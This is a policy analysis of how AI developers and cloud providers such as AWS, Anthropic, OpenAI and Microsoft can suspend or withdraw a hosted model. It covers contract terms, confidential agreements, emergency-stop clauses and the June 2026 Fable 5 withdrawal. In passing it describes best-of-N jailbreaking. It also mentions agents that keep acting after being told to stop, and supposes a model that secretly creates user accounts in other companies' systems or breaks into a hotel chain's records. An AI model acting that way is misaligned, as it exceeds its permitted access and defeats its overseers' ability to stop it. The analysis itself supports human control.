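The safety case begins with attacks that can't be detected from any single request. Anthropic cites best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets past the safeguards. Espionage and extortion campaigns can also look harmless when each request is viewed separately. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds the case of an intruder using stolen credentials, whose requests arrive under a legitimate customer's name and can be recognised only by their unusual behaviour.

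Most of this is an argument for keeping the data, not for letting the developer read it. AWS could in principle run Anthropic's classifiers on text that never leaves AWS. But if an attacker split the work between Bedrock and Google Cloud, each platform would see only part of the pattern, and a developer with access to both might put it together. A developer that can't see real failures will also find it harder to tell whether a fault is in one customer's setup or in the model, and a fault in the model may call for withdrawing it everywhere.

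Anthropic and OpenAI have both been working on a compromise. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets the customer keep the logs in its own cloud account. Automated systems scan a rolling window of those logs for signs of serious misuse and send any flags to the customer's staff. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar system, Private Safety Processing, which also checks across interactions. One risk OpenAI has in mind is an agent that keeps acting after somebody has told it to stop. OpenAI receives the type and severity of the problem but not the text.

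The two systems differ in who learns that something is wrong. In the hotel case, Anthropic's system would alert the airline, which would presumably want to stop the agent. If the airline itself were responsible for the problem, it would still receive the alert, and it is unclear whether Anthropic would get a copy. OpenAI could use its signal to restrict the airline's access, but it couldn't check the label it was acting on against the prompts unless the airline agreed to share them.

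Anthropic plans to offer its system on Bedrock, Google Cloud and Foundry as well as directly. Meanwhile, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero data retention, on Bedrock until 31 December 2026. GitHub offers eligible Copilot customers a similar exemption until the end of the year. Some large companies, in industries such as banking and healthcare, can therefore use very capable models for months without anyone else keeping a searchable record.

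### Evidence that does not come from prompts

A company can also find grounds for a stop without reading any customer content. On 6 August 2025 The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure to store recorded phone calls from mass surveillance of Palestinians. Microsoft (2025), whose standard terms prohibit such use, hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. On 25 September its president, Smith (2025), announced in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that Microsoft had disabled a set of services to a unit within Israel's Ministry of Defense. Davies and Abraham (2025) identified the unit as Unit 8200 in *Israel/OPT*. The evidence included the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services, according to Jewish News' *Microsoft blocks Israel from accessing Gaza intelligence data on its cloud servers*. Smith said that Microsoft had never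 accessed the ministry's content and had relied on its own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. These records supported parts of The Guardian's report, but alone they could hardly have shown what was in the files. Microsoft presumably held many of them before August, and it opened this review only after journalists had found people who could say what the storage was for.

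## What may each party suspend under the terms that customers accept?

Microsoft's standard terms prohibit mass surveillance, which gave it grounds to cut off the Israeli ministry. Companies that use AI models through a cloud accept similar terms, and many accept two sets, one from the cloud company and one from the developer. AWS publishes both sets for Claude on Bedrock. Google and Microsoft write their own terms, so a right that AWS or Anthropic has on Bedrock may not exist on the other clouds.

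### Who sells the model

AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* lists the seller of each developer's models. Anthropic sells Claude, while AWS sells Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. AWS runs the servers for both. The airline can tell from the seller's name whose terms it has accepted, but not who could turn the model off.

An airline that uses Claude on Bedrock has contracts with both Anthropic and AWS. If it uses Qwen on Bedrock, its supplier is AWS, and the only extra terms are the licences that Alibaba published with the weights. Such licences don't usually give the developer a way to cut off one customer of one cloud.

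Cohere, Luma AI and Stability AI also sell their own models on Bedrock. AWS sells those of DeepSeek, Meta, Moonshot and several others, mostly models with public weights. AWS also sells Mistral's models, but some are closed, and customers can't see their weights without Mistral's consent. Mistral's customer terms on Bedrock include no right to suspend anyone, so a suspension there would have to be based on AWS's own terms.

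AWS sells OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models. But AWS Marketplace's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Terra (Amazon Bedrock Edition)* lists OpenAI as the seller of that closed model, which reached Bedrock on 13 July 2026. Customers who use it accept OpenAI's licence. AWS's *Request access to models* still lists OpenAI among the companies whose models AWS doesn't sell through its marketplace. That entry probably dates from when the gpt-oss models were the only OpenAI models on Bedrock.

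A customer accepts the developer's terms, without signing anything, the first time its software calls the model. AWS advises organisations that want to read the terms first to block the model until they have. An engineer at the airline who tries out Claude could therefore commit the airline to a contract its lawyers have never seen. Anthropic forbids people from accepting the terms if they lack the authority to bind their employer, but they can send a test request without anyone checking that authority.

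### Anthropic's right to suspend

In the version of its Bedrock terms dated 18 August 2025, Anthropic may suspend a customer's access to all or part of the service on these grounds:

- Anthropic reasonably believes there is a "risk to or attack on any of the Services".
- The customer or one of its users is breaking the law, Anthropic's usage policy or certain other rules, such as the ban on unapproved resale.
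- The law forbids Anthropic to serve the customer, or serving it would become materially more expensive.
- A vendor cuts off something that Anthropic needs in order to give the customer access.

Anthropic may also suspend a customer that doesn't pay. For the first three grounds, it can act on a reasonable belief without first proving a violation. It promises reasonable efforts to give written notice, but there is no minimum notice period and the notice can come after the suspension. It also promises to restore access once the problem is fixed, where possible. It accepts no liability for what the customer loses in the meantime.

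The cost ground is broad because it doesn't require danger or misconduct. An airline could lose Claude because new rules had made it expensive to serve airlines. On Bedrock, the vendor ground mainly keeps the airline from blaming Anthropic. AWS presumably counts as a vendor, and if it stopped running Claude, the airline would lose access whatever its contract with Anthropic provided.

Termination ends the contract instead of pausing access. The airline can terminate at any time by giving notice, while Anthropic must give 30 days' notice to terminate without cause. Either side has 30 days to fix a serious breach. Anthropic can terminate immediately if it reasonably believes the law prohibits it from serving the customer. Even then, the notice takes effect only when the customer receives it, so suspension is faster.

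The airline has agreed not to object if its access stops, but only AWS can stop access on Bedrock, and this contract doesn't oblige AWS to do so because AWS is not a party to it. Anthropic seems to have adapted the text from its direct terms with few changes, since it still refers to Anthropic's API keys and prepaid credits, whereas Bedrock customers normally use AWS credentials and pay AWS.

### What other developers reserve

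Cohere, a Canadian developer, reserves a right to "require" the company hosting the model to suspend the customer. This wording fits the arrangement better because Cohere can't suspend the customer alone, but the customer's consent still can't bind the host. Whether AWS, as host, has to comply depends on its confidential agreement with Cohere.

Cohere is also slower, because it normally gives a customer 14 days to fix a suspected serious breach or pay an overdue bill before it can require a suspension. It can skip the wait if the suspected breach creates a risk of irreparable harm or a risk to other customers. Cohere gets usage data such as volume from Bedrock, but it sees no prompts or answers unless somebody shares them for technical support, so it would probably hear about a breach from someone else.

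The airline can also suspend a traveller itself, no matter who runs the servers. If one of its travellers breaks Cohere's terms, the airline must tell Cohere and follow its instructions, which may include cutting the traveller off. AWS similarly requires a customer that learns of a violation by an end user to suspend that person immediately. This only works if the airline notices the violation and complies, but it is the only kind of suspension that can remove a single traveller and leave the chatbot running for everyone else.

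Luma, which makes image and video models, may suspend a customer immediately for breaking its rules or for putting other customers or the service at risk. Stability, which makes image models, may suspend or terminate access for any violation, and may change the service as it sees fit. It tries to give reasonable notice but can skip it to limit misuse, comply with the law or deal with "an emergency". Stability also disclaims liability to customers and third parties "other than AWS" for discontinuing the service, which may mean it could be liable to AWS.

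### AWS's own rights

AWS has its own terms with every Bedrock customer, whoever sells the model. Under its Customer Agreement, AWS (2026) may suspend any part of its services immediately upon notice if it reasonably determines that the customer's use poses a security risk to AWS or any third party, could affect other customers' systems, could expose someone to liability, or could be fraudulent. AWS may also suspend services for serious breach, non-payment or insolvency.

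AWS can suspend a customer that has broken no rule, because the security ground for suspension depends on the risk posed by the customer's use, regardless of who is at fault. AWS can also carry out the suspension itself.

The seller's terms become relevant when a model is withdrawn from all customers. AWS promises 12 months' notice before it discontinues a "material functionality" of a service. It makes exceptions for emergencies, risks of harm to AWS or its services, the loss of certain licences, and legal compliance. In those cases it gives as much notice as is reasonably practicable.

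The marketplace rules in AWS's Service Terms also apply to models that other companies sell on Bedrock. Under those rules, AWS may remove a listing without prior notice. Separately, it may disable a product that a customer has already bought if AWS reasonably determines that the product may violate the law or AWS's policies. This partly answers whether removing Claude from the marketplace would cut off existing subscribers. AWS could delist Claude without giving a reason, but it would need to suspect a violation to disable Claude for subscribers under this rule.

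The marketplace rules cover Claude, which Anthropic sells, but not Qwen, which AWS sells. On paper, then, AWS has a slightly freer hand with another company's product than with its own. I don't think much turns on it

 in practice, because the emergency exception would cover either model. It's also unclear whether a single model counts as a material functionality at all. AWS routinely retires models on six months' notice or less, which suggests that it thinks not.

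Customers of Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic runs the servers, accept Anthropic's ordinary commercial terms. AWS may discontinue the product at any time, with prior notice where practicable.

### A customer misuses the model

Suppose a Bedrock customer uses Claude to write thousands of fraudulent emails in a bank's name. Anthropic may suspend the customer's access at once because the customer broke the law or the usage policy. AWS may suspend it because the use could be fraudulent and could harm a third party. Neither company has to give the customer time to correct its conduct first.

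The contracts are strongest in cases of fraud, but Anthropic has difficulty detecting fraud on Bedrock because it can't see the prompts. Customers must answer Anthropic's reasonable questions about who they are and how they use the service. This helps a little, but Anthropic has to suspect a customer before it can ask.

Customers can also be suspended when they have done nothing wrong themselves. Anthropic may suspend the airline if "any User" breaks the usage policy, so one traveller's misuse is enough to justify cutting off the whole chatbot, though Anthropic doesn't have to do so.

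### A government forbids the service

If a government orders Anthropic to stop serving customers in a certain country, Anthropic may suspend those customers or terminate their contracts immediately. An order with legal force presumably counts as a prohibition by "applicable law". An informal request from an official probably doesn't, so Anthropic would have to find another ground or give 30 days' notice.

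AWS's terms set a lower bar, letting it terminate immediately to comply with the law or with "requests of governmental entities", even if a request is not binding. But this right ends the customer's entire AWS agreement, so using it to remove one model would be disproportionate. An airline that keeps its booking system on AWS, for example, could lose hosting for that system too. AWS would more likely use its narrower rights to discontinue a function or drop a listing.

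Each company's terms protect it if the other withdraws, so it matters little which one receives a government order. If the government orders AWS to stop hosting Claude, Anthropic can rely on its vendor clause. If the order goes to Anthropic instead, and Anthropic ends its relationship with AWS or requires a change in how AWS provides the model, AWS has a matching right to terminate customers' agreements.

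Luma may suspend service even if a new law only might increase its liability. Cohere has no specific right to suspend customers when a government forbids the service, but its terms excuse delays caused by acts of government, and its contract with the customer ends if the host stops offering the model. The lack of a specific right probably poses little danger, because a contract doesn't usually oblige a company to break the law.

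### The model is dangerous and nobody has broken a rule

The hardest question is whether Anthropic may suspend the airline's service because of a fault in the model itself. Suppose Anthropic's researchers find that a Claude model sometimes creates hidden user accounts in other companies' systems when it works on long tasks. The airline uses the model only to answer travellers' questions. It has paid its bills and followed every policy, and no law yet forbids the service.

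The only ground for suspension that comes close to covering the hidden accounts is a "risk to or attack on any of the Services", which Anthropic defines as its own products, tools and documentation. On a narrow reading, the clause is about security threats to those products, such as stolen credentials or a flood of malicious traffic. That reading fits another part of the contract, where Anthropic asks customers to report compromised accounts and denial-of-service attacks that may affect the Services. Read this way, the clause would not cover the hidden accounts, because they endanger other companies without disrupting Anthropic's service.

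A broader reading is possible because the model is part of the Services, and a model that breaks into other companies could bring lawsuits or a ban that would threaten the product. Anthropic needs only a reasonable belief that this threat exists. The contract also treats neither side as its drafter, which weakens customers' common argument that unclear wording should count against the company that wrote it.

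The broader reading seems fairly likely to hold if the model endangers Anthropic's systems or other customers' accounts, and less likely if only outsiders are at risk. If making the model safe to serve would be expensive, a lawyer for Anthropic could also invoke the cost ground, but that argument would be strained.

The gap is widest before a model has hurt anyone, when a warning would be most useful, and it narrows afterward. In the earlier example, an airline's agent broke into a hotel chain's records without being told to. Anthropic holds a customer responsible for all activity under its account, so it could probably treat the break-in as the airline's violation and suspend the airline. AWS could suspend the airline without blaming it, because the agent plainly posed a security risk to a third party.

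A developer could close this gap with wording like that in OpenAI's *Business Terms*, which were written for customers who buy directly from OpenAI. They let OpenAI suspend access to prevent a "credible risk of harm or liability" to itself, its services or any third party. That covers the hidden accounts, however "service" is defined. OpenAI's Services Agreement (2025) has probably replaced these terms, and neither document necessarily governs OpenAI's models on Bedrock or Azure. But Anthropic could add a few similar words to its own terms on 30 days' notice.

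The vague wording is more likely to matter when the evidence of danger is thin, because it could give a cautious lawyer a reason to wait. Suppose Anthropic got AWS to withdraw the model and a court later found that no listed ground applied. The airline might have a claim, because Anthropic disclaims liability only for suspensions on the listed grounds. But a general limit would still rule out lost profits and cap recovery at the fees the airline had paid over the previous 12 months. Anthropic also provides the service "as available" and doesn't guarantee that it will be uninterrupted. Claims from thousands of customers could add up, but it is hard to imagine Anthropic leaving a plainly dangerous model running to avoid them.

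AWS is again better placed, because it may suspend any customer whose use endangers others and may discontinue a function at short notice to address an emergency. It would still have to learn of the fault, most likely from Anthropic.

The table compares what each company may do under its customer terms. It doesn't show whether the company could carry out the stop itself.

| Whose terms | A customer misuses the model | A government forbids the service | The model is dangerous and nobody has broken a rule |
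|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, for Claude on Bedrock | Suspend at once | Suspend or terminate at once | Unclear; otherwise terminate with 30 days' notice |
| Cohere, for its models on Bedrock | Require suspension after 14 days, or sooner if the risk is serious | No specific right to suspend | No clear right |
| Luma, for its models on Bedrock | Suspend at once | Suspend at once | Suspend only if the customer's actions create a risk |
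| Stability, for its models on Bedrock | Suspend, without notice if necessary | Probably change or stop the service | Probably change or stop the service |
| AWS, for all Bedrock customers | Suspend upon notice | Discontinue the model, or terminate the whole agreement | Suspend uses that endanger others, or discontinue the model in an emergency |
| OpenAI, for direct customers | Suspend for repeated or material violations | Suspend | Suspend if there is a credible risk of harm |

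### The uptime guarantee

AWS also promises a level of availability for Bedrock, so an airline might hope for a credit when a model disappears. The *Amazon Bedrock Service Level Agreement* (2023) gives a customer a credit of 10% of its monthly Bedrock charges in a region if availability there falls below 99.9%, 25% if it falls below 99%, and 100% if it falls below 95%. If all the airline's requests failed for three days in a 30-day month, availability would be about 90%, and the airline could claim a credit for the whole month's charges.

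A customer would probably receive no service credit for a deliberate stop. AWS excludes any suspension or termination that its agreement allows, along with anything outside its reasonable control, which might include a developer's decision or a government's order. It also excludes failures caused by underlying software that makes a model inoperable. It counts only requests for models "that are available on Amazon Bedrock", so requests for a withdrawn model may not count.

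AWS's way of counting failures also works against the customer. AWS counts a request as failed only if it returns a 500 error, the standard code for a server fault, so a permission error does not count. If the airline gives up and sends no requests for five minutes, AWS treats Bedrock as fully available to it during that time.

The credits are normally the customer's only remedy for downtime. This may be hard on the airline, but it gives AWS one less reason to hesitate before withdrawing a model. AWS loses the revenue from that model, but probably doesn't have to compensate the customers who were using it.

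### Retirement is slower

Most models leave Bedrock through retirement. For models launched since 7 September 2026, AWS's *Model lifecycle* describes a "Legacy" period that lasts six months for most models and 45 days for the rest. During this period, new customers can't start using the model, and existing customers may lose access if they don't use it for 15 days. AWS then removes the model from all its regions, and requests fail.

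Models launched before that date have somewhat different rules, according to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*. AWS keeps each one on Bedrock for at least 12 months, including a Legacy period of at least six months. After the first three months of the Legacy period, the developer may raise the price for remaining customers. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, entered its Legacy period on 8 July 2026, became eligible for higher prices on 8 October, and is due to leave Bedrock on 8 January 2027.

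AWS's dates don't always match the six-month rule. In its main US regions, Claude 3 Haiku had exactly six months between its Legacy date of 10 March 2026 and its end date of 10 September. In Mumbai, Singapore and Seoul, it had 34 days, from 10 October to 13 November. Perhaps AWS thought customers there had already had fair warning, since it had begun retiring the model elsewhere in March. A model retired in one country may therefore keep running in others for months.

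The usual notice periods are far too long for an emergency, and AWS's general retirement rules don't provide a faster way to retire a dangerous model. GPT-6.1 Sol on Bedrock instead follows OpenAI's retirement terms, including their exceptions for safety or compliance, and AWS promises no separate minimum period. OpenAI therefore appears to have some control over when AWS retires the model, and it may be able to shorten the notice if the model is unsafe. For Claude on Bedrock, only AWS's retirement dates apply, even if Anthropic publishes different ones.

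AWS allows a customer to keep using a retired model after its end date under a private arrangement with the developer, and it doesn't publish a list of these arrangements. A model that returns errors to the airline may therefore still answer requests from a larger customer that negotiated an extension.

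## What do the agreements between developers and clouds say about stopping a model?

Developers and clouds settle many things between themselves, including the private extensions for retired models. In an emergency, the most important agreement is the one under which a developer supplies its model to a cloud, because it determines whether the cloud has to act when the developer asks. Most of these agreements are confidential. The public record consists of a stock-market filing, some trial evidence, company statements and press reports, which contain far more about money than about stopping a model.

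### Anthropic's filing

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed a Form S-1, the document a US company files before it first sells shares to the public. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reviews the 33 exhibits filed with it. They include a chip lease, two office leases, and five financing agreements with AWS, Google and the chip company Broadcom. The article lists no agreement on hosting or reselling Claude. Anthropic also blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements it attached, including chip prices and the revenue targets behind Google's funding.

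Rijo (2026), in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*, quotes the filing on Anthropic's plan to contract directly with customers "while paying a fee to each CSP" (cloud service provider). A company that sells its own product through another company's store can usually withdraw it, so Anthropic probably has some right to withdraw Claude. The reported parts of the filing don't settle whether AWS must also cut off customers who are already using the model, or how quickly.

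More detail is available about the separate contracts under which Anthropic buys computing capacity. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic can end these agreements with Amazon, Google and Microsoft only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach. If AWS refused to remove a dangerous Claude model from Bedrock, Anthropic couldn't respond by ending its computing agreement with Amazon unless the refusal also counted as a serious breach of that agreement, which seems unlikely if hosting has its own contract.

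Customer documents give more indirect evidence about these agreements. AWS enforces Anthropic's data-review condition for Fable 5 on Bedrock, so Anthropic can evidently get AWS to accept conditions on how AWS offers a model. Cohere's customer terms reserve the right to require the host to suspend a customer, which suggests that Cohere's agreement with AWS gives it that right. The safety exceptions in OpenAI's retirement terms, which AWS follows for GPT-6.1 Sol, are the best public sign that a developer can get a model off Bedrock early. But these exceptions only let AWS remove the model before the notice period ends, and don't oblige it to do so by any particular time.

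### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint committee, the Deployment Safety Board, to review new models, which Microsoft described in an update for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit. The two companies agreed on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needs a review before its first release or before it goes into further products. Staff document for the board how they identified, measured and managed the model's risks, sometimes with results from outside evaluators. The process dates from 2021, and the board used it for GPT-4 among other models. Microsoft then separately reviews the model inside the finished product.

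In its description of the board, Microsoft doesn't name the members or explain what happens if the two companies disagree. It mentions reviews before release but no power to halt a model that customers already use. The board may have had that power in practice, but a committee that works from carefully prepared documents seems poorly suited to an emergency outside working hours.

In at least one reported case, Microsoft went ahead without the board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of the Bing search engine in India in 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Kokotajlo had heard that Microsoft didn't get the board's approval first, according to the copy of the article on The Lowdown Blog (2024). The board learned of the test through reports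 that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and did nothing to stop a wider rollout.

Kokotajlo was passing on what others had told him, and Microsoft at first denied it. In the NZ Herald's version of the story, a Microsoft spokesperson said the tests had not used any OpenAI model. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises an April 2026 New Yorker investigation based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. The New Yorker's reporters found that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the board's clearance, reportedly against OpenAI's advice. Microsoft has since confirmed the story, although accounts differ on when.

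The India test was a release, but an attempt to stop a model would have the same weakness. Microsoft had a working copy of the model and could run it whether or not the board approved. According to a Lokmat Times summary of a Wall Street Journal report, a few teams inside Microsoft had access to the weights of OpenAI's models. It's unclear whether the board lacked the power to block the wider rollout or chose not to use it, which matters a good deal to anyone hoping to rely on a board like this in an emergency.

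### Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models

The licence probably matters more than the board, because it gives Microsoft the right to keep using the models. In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI announced an agreement that extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products to 2032. The rights include models built after OpenAI reaches artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most valuable work as well as people can), subject to safety guardrails. The announcement did not specify the guardrails or who would judge whether Microsoft had met them. The agreement also kept Azure as the only cloud for OpenAI's API. The companies must have relaxed that restriction since, because AWS now serves OpenAI's closed models on Bedrock.

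OpenAI has no technical way to make Microsoft stop serving a model on Azure, so much depends on the guardrails in their contract. If these include a duty to remove a model that OpenAI finds unsafe, OpenAI could insist on removal and sue if Microsoft refused, though a lawsuit would be far too slow if the danger were immediate. If the guardrails only require Microsoft to test models and filter their output, Microsoft could argue that it may keep serving the model until 2032. The announcement is consistent with both readings.

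The forum post *OpenAI-Microsoft partnership*, which describes an earlier stage of the relationship, argues that if OpenAI has to share its models, Microsoft's decisions determine whether an unsafe one reaches the public, however careful OpenAI is. But the post adds that Microsoft launched Bing Chat without the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had already refined using human feedback, so Microsoft apparently didn't get every model immediately. This is a fair objection for a first release but not for a stop, because Microsoft must already have any model that OpenAI wants to withdraw from Azure.

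The trial in Musk v. OpenAI, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's turn towards profit, has revealed more about investors' rights than about deployment. According to Lopatto's (2026) live coverage, Microsoft's Mike Wetter testified that all the investors in OpenAI's partnership had "major decision rights". Such rights usually concern things like selling the company or changing its structure. I would not read them as a say in whether a model stays online, and Wetter is not reported to have claimed that they are.

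### Do the safety frameworks reach partner platforms?

Developers publish safety frameworks that commit them to certain tests and safeguards for dangerous models. A framework binds only the developer that adopts it, so it could at most require that developer to ask a cloud to stop a model, or to supply models only to clouds that have agreed in advance to stop them.

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to taking a model out of use if it could not protect the model adequately by other means. For models that needed stricter safeguards, Anthropic also had to document how those safeguards would work on a partner's platform. The policy didn't explain how Anthropic would remove a model from servers its staff can't access. Anthropic has since revised the policy, so this version is better evidence of what the company had considered than of what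 it promises now.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee reviews the company's safety decisions. Under OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), the committee oversees safety practices at OpenAI and its "controlled affiliates", including how they deploy models. OpenAI doesn't control Microsoft or Amazon, so the committee could presumably tell OpenAI to request a stop on Azure or Bedrock, but it couldn't order Microsoft or AWS to stop the model. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, told Fortune (2025) that it can request delays to a model's release until certain protections are in place. His example, like the one for the Deployment Safety Board, is about launches.

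### Who loses money when a model stops

Without a clear duty, a cloud's response would depend partly on its commercial interests, and so would a developer's willingness to ask.

Sales through the clouds made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). Herrera and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, put total revenue for those six months at $16.28 billion. At that level, sales through the clouds averaged about $43 million a day, and the clouds took a fee on them. Withdrawing one model would put only part of that revenue at risk, since many customers would switch to another Claude model.

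Anthropic wouldn't save much by stopping a model, because it owes the clouds minimum payments even for computers it doesn't use. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, takes the latest minimums from the amended filing:

| Cloud company | Minimum Anthropic must spend | Period ends |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | July 2033 |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | April 2036 |
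| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | May 2033 |

These bills are a reason to keep selling, but not a very strong reason to keep selling one particular model, because Anthropic manages its computers as a single pool and could use the spare capacity for other models. Losing customers is probably the bigger worry. Herrera and Kahn note that many customers can cut their use or end their contracts with little or no notice, so a long withdrawal could send them to a competitor permanently.

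Stopping a model could also affect Anthropic's funding. Zinner reports that Google has agreed to provide up to $20 billion more through December 2030, but can defer some of it if Anthropic misses revenue targets for the preceding twelve months. Anthropic says it has historically exceeded those targets. Losing a few days of sales would barely change a twelve-month total, but losing its best model for half a year might change it noticeably. Amazon's further $15 billion depends on computing capacity instead, so a stop is less likely to affect it.

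The clouds' shares in Anthropic are worth much more to them than the fees on any one model. A 12% ownership cap kept Amazon from converting all its older loans into shares, so it presumably owns close to 12%. At the $965 billion valuation that Fortune (2026) gives, a 12% stake would be worth about $116 billion. Amazon could lose a good part of that if a Claude model caused a disaster, and some of it if a sudden shutdown frightened investors. My guess is that this makes AWS more willing to carry out a stop that Anthropic requests and less willing to start one itself.

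Amazon and Google can't use their shares in Anthropic to block it from stopping a model. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its business partners mainly hold a class of stock with no votes except where the law requires them. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can generally elect most of the directors. A cloud would have to apply any pressure through its contracts or informally.

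Amazon and Google also make models that compete with Claude. Either could gain customers while Claude was unavailable, so each has some reason to restore it slowly. I doubt this outweighs the fees and the shares, but a developer would be sensible to write its contract as if it might.

Microsoft has had a similarly large interest in OpenAI. California Insider reports from the Musk trial that a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board set a target return of $92 billion on a $13 billion investment, rising by 20% a year from 2025. Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella answered that the return could also have been zero or negative. The October 2025 agreement replaced these terms with a stake of about 27%. Under both sets of terms, Microsoft gains if OpenAI's models sell and loses if one of them ruins OpenAI.

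### What an emergency clause would need

In the earlier example, Larkfield's contract gave it the right to have Brannock remove its model within 24 hours, but left out most of the terms that would have made that right useful on a Saturday night.

The clause should first settle who may call for a stop. Larkfield would name a few people with that authority and give Brannock a way to check their identity, because otherwise anyone who could forge a notice could shut down the model for thousands of customers. Brannock should probably also be able to stop the model on its own, since its logs may show an attack that Larkfield can't see. If Brannock sells a competing model, Larkfield would want written reasons soon after such a stop.

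The call has to reach someone who is awake and can switch the model off, so a legal notice address isn't enough. Larkfield should also need only a reasonable belief that the model is dangerous, and any argument about the evidence should come later. If the belief is wrong, customers lose some hours of service. That can be serious for a hospital, so the parties might agree in advance on a short list of customers who keep access, or on a safer model to replace the dangerous one.

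A single 24-hour deadline is too crude. Brannock could promise, for example, to answer within 15 minutes, block new requests within an hour, and take longer to work out which customers were affected. Blocking requests can happen sooner because it doesn't require anyone to understand the fault first. The clause would also have to cover agents halfway through a task, because cutting one off could leave, say, a payment sent but not recorded.

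Larkfield then needs proof that the model has stopped. Brannock could report when each region and endpoint last answered a request. Larkfield could check some of this by opening an ordinary customer account and sending test requests. These tests would not show whether the model was still running for customers with private arrangements, like those that keep retired models running on Bedrock, so Brannock would have to list the exceptions.

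The last matter is how the model returns to service. If Larkfield decided on the stop, it seems right that Brannock shouldn't restart the model without Larkfield's written agreement. If Brannock decided on it, Larkfield would want a deadline for Brannock to either restore the model or explain what still needs fixing, because a precautionary stop could otherwise become permanent.

The table compares these terms with the closest wording about hosted models in customer terms, company statements and the reported parts of Anthropic's filing.

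| Term | Closest public wording | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Who may call for a stop | Cohere may require the host to suspend a customer | Removing a model for all customers |
| Whom to call | None | A staffed contact who can switch the model off |
| How much danger is enough | AWS may discontinue a function at short notice in an emergency | Whether AWS must act on the developer's judgement |
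| Response time | OpenAI's retirement terms have safety exceptions | A deadline for the cloud |
| Proof of completion | None | All of it |
| Return to service | Anthropic promises customers to restore suspended access where possible | Who decides, between the developer and the cloud |

The confidential agreements may well contain better terms than these, since lawyers for companies of this size will have thought about emergencies. A cloud can also act quickly even when its contract doesn't require it to, as AWS did in June 2026, when Fable 5 disappeared from every platform within hours. But in that case a government order had already decided that the model would be stopped. A developer with only its own test results would have to rely on its contract or persuade the cloud to act.

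## What happened when Claude Fable 5 was withdrawn from every platform in June 2026?

The US government intervened three days after Fable 5 went on sale. Anthropic released it on Tuesday 9 June 2026 together with Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model. Anyone could buy Fable 5, which came with classifiers meant to block dangerous requests, especially about hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for using AI to defend software against attack.

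Several companies offered Fable 5 from the start. AWS (2026) offered it through Bedrock, where AWS runs the servers, and through Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic runs them. Gerstenhaber (2026), in *Claude Fable 5*, announced it on Google Cloud, which at the time sold Claude only as a Google-managed service. It was also available in GitHub Copilot and Microsoft Foundry. No single company could switch off all of these copies, because Anthropic, AWS and Google each ran some of them.

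### The order

A letter from Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reached the company at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June (all times here are Eastern). NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a copy of a Bloomberg story, quotes the letter's main sentence, which required Anthropic to get an "individually-validated license" before exporting either model or transferring it to any foreign person, wherever that person was. The letter cited export-control law but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary.

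The order left American citizens free to use Fable 5. But it took effect immediately and covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it withdrew the model for everyone.

Selling through clouds makes such a check even harder. If a traveller in Chicago types a question into the airline's chatbot, the airline might have a passport number on file. AWS knows only that the request came from the airline's account, and on Bedrock Anthropic doesn't see the request at all. Stopping only some end users would have required every company in the chain to pass on information that most of them don't have.

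Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the letter as an action specific to one company, Anthropic, so AWS, Google and Microsoft seem to have got their instructions from Anthropic, not the government. According to the Harvard Law Review, Bloomberg didn't publish the letter until 16 June, so customers had to rely on Anthropic's summary and press reports for the first few days.

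### Friday evening

Anthropic posted the first notice on its status page at 8:50 pm, saying it had suspended access to both models. IsDown, a service that collects companies' outage notices, recorded the time in *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026).

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted at 9:01 pm that Fable 5 was still working in Anthropic's chat and coding products. He also ran a script that sent "hi" to Fable 5 through the first-party API about once a minute. The 36th request succeeded at 9:57:59, and the 37th failed at 9:59:00. That was 4 hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived and 69 minutes after the status page had listed the model as suspended.

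On the one account Willison's script tested, the model went from working normally to unavailable in about a minute. Anthropic may have cut off other accounts earlier or later. It presumably spent most of the preceding four and a half hours reading the letter, deciding what to do and preparing for the change. The error message already included a link to Anthropic's statement and advice to use Opus 4.8 instead.

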